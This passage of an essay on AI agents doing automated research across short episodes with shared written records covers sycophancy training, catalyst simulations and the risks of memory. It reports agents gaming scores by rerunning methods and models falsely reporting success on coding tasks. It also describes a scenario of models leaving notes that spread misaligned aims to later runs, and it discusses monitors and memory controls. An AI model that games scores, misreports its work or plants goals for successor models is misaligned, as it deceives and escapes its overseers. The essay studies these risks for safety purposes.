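Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system while the agents worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. With the forum, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Without it, they closed 17.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the literature survey lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition ran once. The results suggest shared records help, but neither comparison tests fresh sessions against one continuous session.

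The agents' win over 28 human researchers also calls for caution. It covers seven of the ten failures, for which the researchers submitted 30 ideas, and it took the agents an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing them run and could not revise them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of that many noisy scores will usually overstate how good the method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, but some of those ideas might have needed only a second attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

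Starting from a human idea did not help the agents, but this result covers only the choice of training method, because people set the goal in all 60 runs. With or without a human idea to start from, the agents read the same human literature and mostly followed it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published approach, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On two failures, though, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better.

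Even a fixed score does not guarantee honest progress. A monitor identified 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier result.

In a longer version, twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger models and reduced all ten failures together. This is good evidence that short sessions and a written record can sustain a search well beyond the limits of a single session. An earlier Anthropic project, on training a strong model with a weaker model's supervision, had the same structure. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic says that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played."

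That role included deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They add that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes each attempt slow. The probe project has the first problem, since no benchmark tests for the lies that worry the laboratory.

### Two weeks on a catalyst

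Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, describe a project that had no single score to improve. Their system studied which metal in the copper-zinc alloys that industry uses to make methanol moves to the surface when molecules from the surrounding gas stick to it. Over about two weeks, its agents ran simulations that took roughly 970 processor-hours, revised their plan six times and wrote a complete manuscript.

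The system keeps its memory in two parts. One is a record of plans, results, failures, human decisions and scientific claims, with each claim marked as tentative, validated or rejected. The other is the agents' current interpretation of that record, which Fei and colleagues call the scientific mental model. The agents periodically rebuild this interpretation from the record instead of carrying it forward from step to step. This avoids writing summaries from summaries and should keep the agents from holding beliefs that the evidence no longer supports. In a small test, the system caught 15 of 16 real flaws with the mental model and 10 without it.

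In one episode, agents corrected the direction of the work using written evidence. An early draft mainly claimed that formate, a molecule involved in making methanol, has opposite effects on two crystal faces of copper. A separate auditing agent noticed that the two simulations also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. New simulations at matched densities showed the same effect on both faces when formate was sparse. The effect reversed on one face, but only at higher densities, so the difference that the draft attributed to the shape of the surface depended on density.

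People stepped in sixteen times. They wrote the initial specification, made four technical corrections, steered the goal twice, and handled nine decisions that the agents referred to them. One of those decisions was whether to use computing time on the new formate simulations, so a person helped decide how the project responded to the flaw an agent had found. The goal changed twice during the run, matching the number of times people steered it, which suggests that people were behind both changes.

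These people did not have to follow every calculation, because the system gave them a structured summary at each decision. They also could not steer informally, as the software logged every intervention so that later agents could read it. Such a log would suit the probe project well, since the week-ten model would otherwise have no record of a remark the week-nine supervisor heard in a corridor. Still, the evidence comes from one run on one question. Fei and colleagues did not compare the system with other research agents or test it on this question with parts removed.

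### The decision that people have kept

In all these cases, people chose the problem and models made many choices about methods. ScienceFlow and Arbor, with its hypothesis trees, fit the same pattern because both worked towards scores that somebody else had set. Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the questions, but they gave their agents more freedom over what would count as an answer, with poor results. Nobody has shown whether models can choose a good agenda through a series of short episodes.

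The laboratories' practice does not settle the matter either, because people may have kept control of research direction for different reasons. Anthropic believes models are still worse than people at setting it. OpenAI lists setting priorities alongside decisions to pause or release a system, which a company might want people to make however good its models became.

The people who choose the direction also remember the project. A researcher who opens a fresh session for every task can remember why she chose the last one, so the laboratory has a persistent director even if all its models start fresh. The success of this arrangement therefore doesn't show whether direction requires a lasting memory or only good judgment, which people currently have more of than models do. A laboratory could begin to separate these explanations without a six-month trial. Once a month, it could ask an experienced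 researcher who had not followed the probe project to read the record and choose the next month's work, then compare that choice and the reasons for it with the regular supervisor's.

Anthropic argues that leaving this decision to humans would not slow research down much. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. It also suggests that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other skills they once lacked, although it allows that more data and computing power might never produce it. Meanwhile, each person would spend most of the day on direction and steer far more work than before.

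That would change the human director's position too. A director who supervises one probe project can remember why the third repair failed, but with twenty projects will have to rely on whatever the agents wrote down. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

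## Does a lasting record bring back the risks that short episodes were meant to remove?

A supervisor with twenty projects depends on what the agents wrote down, and so does every model that starts work on a Monday. A record that included reasons, predictions and stopping rules as well as results would help them both. But if the probe project's record were good enough for the week-twenty model to carry on a plan from week three as if it had made the plan itself, twenty-six models that each forget everything might together behave like one agent that has worked for six months. The laboratory chose short episodes to avoid relying on the good intentions of such an agent.

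Decision theory partly supports this objection. If a handover summary always leads a fresh model to the choice it would have made with full memory, the series of models will act just as a persistent agent with the same weights would. But this holds only for the choices that the summary supports. A two-page summary can contain everything a model needs to pick the next experiment and nothing that would help it pursue an aim of its own for several weeks. So whether the record brings back the risks of a long-lived agent depends on what it contains, who wrote it and which parts each model sees.

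*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that all the pieces of a goal may be stored in files outside a model without being in its context when it acts. This makes unwanted goals somewhat less worrying, but safety rules can be missed in the same way. A model that searches its files for investment advice, for example, may not retrieve them. Still, shared writing can connect separate runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated through more than 70,000 messages and files.

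### Goals in the notes

The most direct worry is that a model writes down a goal in one episode and adopts it in later ones. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a model that behaves well in nearly every run but occasionally forms a longer-term aim and leaves a note encouraging later runs to share it. Such aims are especially likely to spread because a model seeking future influence has a reason to influence its successors. Tests before deployment could miss the problem, since the aim would be rare or absent at that stage. Redwood Research also counts codebases and Slack workspaces as possible memory, so forbidding diary-like notes would not be enough. It calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example.

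A model's behavior can shift without any such intention. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that a new belief can change how an agent applies unchanged goals, as a child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian. In the probe project, a week-six note might contain the claim that no lie detector can work without access to the laboratory's newest models. Later models might believe this and spend their weeks arguing for access instead of improving the probe.

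Experimental evidence suggests that models can pick up a predecessor's direction. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize a simulated hedge fund's profits while other messages pressed them to reduce emissions. Working alone for 30 steps, every newer model kept to the goal almost perfectly, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further in the same direction, although their instructions still gave the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal, and in a harder version of the test only GPT-5.1 did.

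In that harder version, several models invested new money according to the right goal but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. The week-ten model could make a similar mistake by accepting the right question but building on a dataset the week-five model had chosen for a different question. But the models in this experiment continued from their predecessor's entire transcript, which probably influenced them more than a two-page summary would. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect varied a good deal when the researchers moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room.

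### The same weights every Monday

A disposition in the model's weights persists without a record, because every episode starts from the same weights. The laboratory therefore can't treat twenty-six episodes as twenty-six independent chances of getting a trustworthy researcher.

The record makes more difference when a disposition appears only now and then. Suppose each episode has a 2% chance of producing an unwanted aim. Without a record, the laboratory should expect about half an affected episode in six months (26 × 0.02 = 0.52). Now suppose that an affected model always leaves a note and that every later model adopts the aim. The expected number becomes

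Σ<sub>*k*=1</sub><sup>26</sup> (1 − 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>) ≈ 6.

The chance that the aim appears at all is 41% with or without a lasting record, but a record can make the aim last for several months instead of one week. These figures are for the worst case, in which every later model follows the note. The hedge-fund experiment suggests that some models would ignore it.

### Mistakes that leave descendants

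Errors can carry over from one session to the next even if no model has an aim of its own. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service and records that the service failed. In later sessions the agent avoids the service, so it never finds out that the service works again. The paper proposes storing several possible explanations with probabilities, so that trying again remains an option.

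Correcting the original note may not be enough to remove a wrong lesson. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong lesson shapes an agent's next actions, and a model that later learns from the record of those actions draws the same wrong lesson. Suppose the week-six model blames the probe design for failures that the data loader caused, and later models test only the alternative design in weeks seven to eleven. If somebody then deletes the week-six note, the record will still contain five weeks of work on one design and almost none on the other, and a new model may conclude from this that the first design was hopeless. The paper reports associations between old and new lessons that fit this account but do not prove it.

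Summaries can also introduce errors that none of the sources contain. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. Its memory condensed these figures to a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that no email supported.

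A mistake like that is easy to recognize once somebody looks at the emails, but research conclusions can be much harder to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what could go wrong if research agents had no hidden goals. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and they count steering a body of research as one.

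AI-written research will probably contain errors that are unusually hard to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Models may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And models can produce work so quickly that reviewers have to rush.

Individually sound results can lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming but all depend on one questionable assumption. In the probe project, ten weekly results might all support the probe but come from the same set of test questions. If those questions have a flaw, the ten results provide little more evidence than one.

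In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this, because the release of a dangerous model may be what exposes the error. If the laboratory used its probe to decide whether a new system was honest, a slanted conclusion from week five could go uncorrected until that release. Their paper is mainly an argument, and they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They also cite figures for impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

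### What people can do with a written record

The main reply to the objection is that people can read, edit and withhold a record, which they can't do with knowledge that an agent has learned into its weights. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in ai agents poses risks that should be studied*, expected memory to improve agents' planning as well as create new dangers. A post with the same argument, *episodic memory in ai agents poses new safety risks*, proposes that people should be able to interpret the memories, that developers should keep them separate from the weights, and that users, but not agents, should be able to add or delete them. Taken strictly, this last rule would stop the AI researcher from leaving notes. A looser version would let it add notes while people decided which ones to pass on to later episodes.

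Records also help people judge work whose quality they can't see directly. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer often has good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer. This evidence is harder to get for an AI, but a record of the experiments it ran and the results it left out can supply some of it.

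A record becomes harder to read as it grows. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days to study its agents' messages and about 1,300 long transcripts. METR reports that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents." The probe project is much smaller, but forty logs a week would come to 1,040 in six months.

The laboratory can know what it is telling its models without reading every log. Twenty-six handover summaries come to 52 pages, which a supervisor can read with care, and the software can list every other file a model opens. But the supervisor can't tell from the summaries alone whether they represent the logs fairly. Asking a model to check this helps only partly. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that no method of checking memories against an agent's history worked consistently across models, and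 that stricter checks could reject more of the valid memories. If a model instead picks the most important logs for a person to read, the person has to trust its selection, a drawback that Bowkis and colleagues note about selecting key papers.

In a different proposed test, an agent would periodically condense a body of research into a few new pieces of work, and a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these alone. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real project, but the laboratory could use it to test its handover summaries. A good score would show that a summary conveyed the project's conclusions, but not that the conclusions were true.

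The laboratory would also have to repeat its tests as the record grows, because a record that caused no trouble in week four could still do so in week twenty. Al-Tawaha and colleagues repeatedly gave assistants the same requests as their memories filled with ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. Unsafe responses that came from memory tended to become more common as the memory grew. Shuffling the stored material suggested that its content, rather than its order, was mainly responsible. Most of the failures they describe are privacy leaks, outdated facts and unsupported claims, not signs of hidden goals.

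Another limit of editing is that a new goal may not redirect a model that can still see its earlier actions. Menon and colleagues also changed a model's instructions from maximizing profits to reducing emissions, while leaving its earlier actions in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting mostly switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. So if the people in charge of the probe project change its purpose, they should consider removing some of the old history as well as rewriting the goal.

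Withholding notes is the most dependable of these measures, because a note can't influence a model that never receives it. Redwood Research suggests separate memory banks, periodic deletion, and monitoring by a copy of the model that has no access to the shared memory. This monitor would not pick up mistakes from the notes, but it would still have the same weights, and it might miss a bad decision because it lacked the context to recognize one.

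### Who directs, and who writes Monday's pages

The laboratory can divide these jobs in several ways. If *a person keeps the direction*, the models receive a task for the week and the facts they need. On current evidence this sacrifices little quality, since models have done poorly at directing open-ended research themselves. It does take up the person's time, and the project inherits that person's blind spots. Most of what persists between episodes is in the person's memory, but not all of it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even well-defined tasks involve decisions about what to look for and how to present it. If enough of these decisions leaned the same way, they could steer the project without its supervisor realizing it.

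If *models propose and a person selects*, the person has less to do but sees only the options the models offer. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body. The role has a weakness because experts have been poor at forecasting which untried ideas will work. The person can stop a recognizably bad plan, but a bias shared by every option will get through. A small trial of each option would help. Keeping the person's choices out of the training data would also help, because the models would then not learn what that person tends to approve.

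With *several fresh-context models that rank the options independently*, no judge has a past decision to defend, and the laboratory can keep each one from seeing the others' rankings. The averaged forecasts of fresh models in *RTASTE* were slightly better than those of the agents that had designed the experiments, so the loss in quality may be small when the options are well described. But the judges will tend to favor obvious ideas, and they are less independent than they look. *KEEPER* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same errors recurring across independent samples from language models. If five judges are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when they all make the same errors. The shared weights persist under this arrangement, as does any slant in the record that all the judges read.

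Short episodes leave the most persistence when a model writes its own handover, because it then controls what its successor learns about the project. The notes may also be poor. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents full control of their own memory as they worked through a series of colored-grid puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | After 400 steps |
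|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first, but some or all of the benefit later disappeared. By the end, only Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. Repeated rewriting seems to be the cause. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote notes from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the notes in one pass, but when it revised them after each puzzle, it solved only about half by the tenth round. Some of the rewritten lessons no longer stated when they applied.

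These results favor having a fresh model write Monday's pages from the original logs, instead of the model that finished on Friday. The software could then delete the pages at the end of the week. Wang and colleagues tested a similar system, which kept records of past attempts and their outcomes but wrote new guidance for each task and then deleted it. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Keeping old lessons alongside the records gave worse results than keeping the records alone, again in seven of nine. In the probe project, this arrangement would also prevent a model from addressing its successor directly through the summary, although its code and results would still reach the next week.

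The tasks in these experiments were short, such as shopping on a simulated website, and a research project would lose more by discarding its interpretations. Zhang and colleagues also accept that raw records eventually grow too large to use without condensing. If the week-twelve model works out why the probe fails on medical questions, the laboratory will not want every later model to work it out again. It could keep an explanation like this as a separate entry, linked to the experiments behind it, and have a person approve it before it went into any more summaries. But that person would have to judge whether the explanation was right, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get such judgments wrong.
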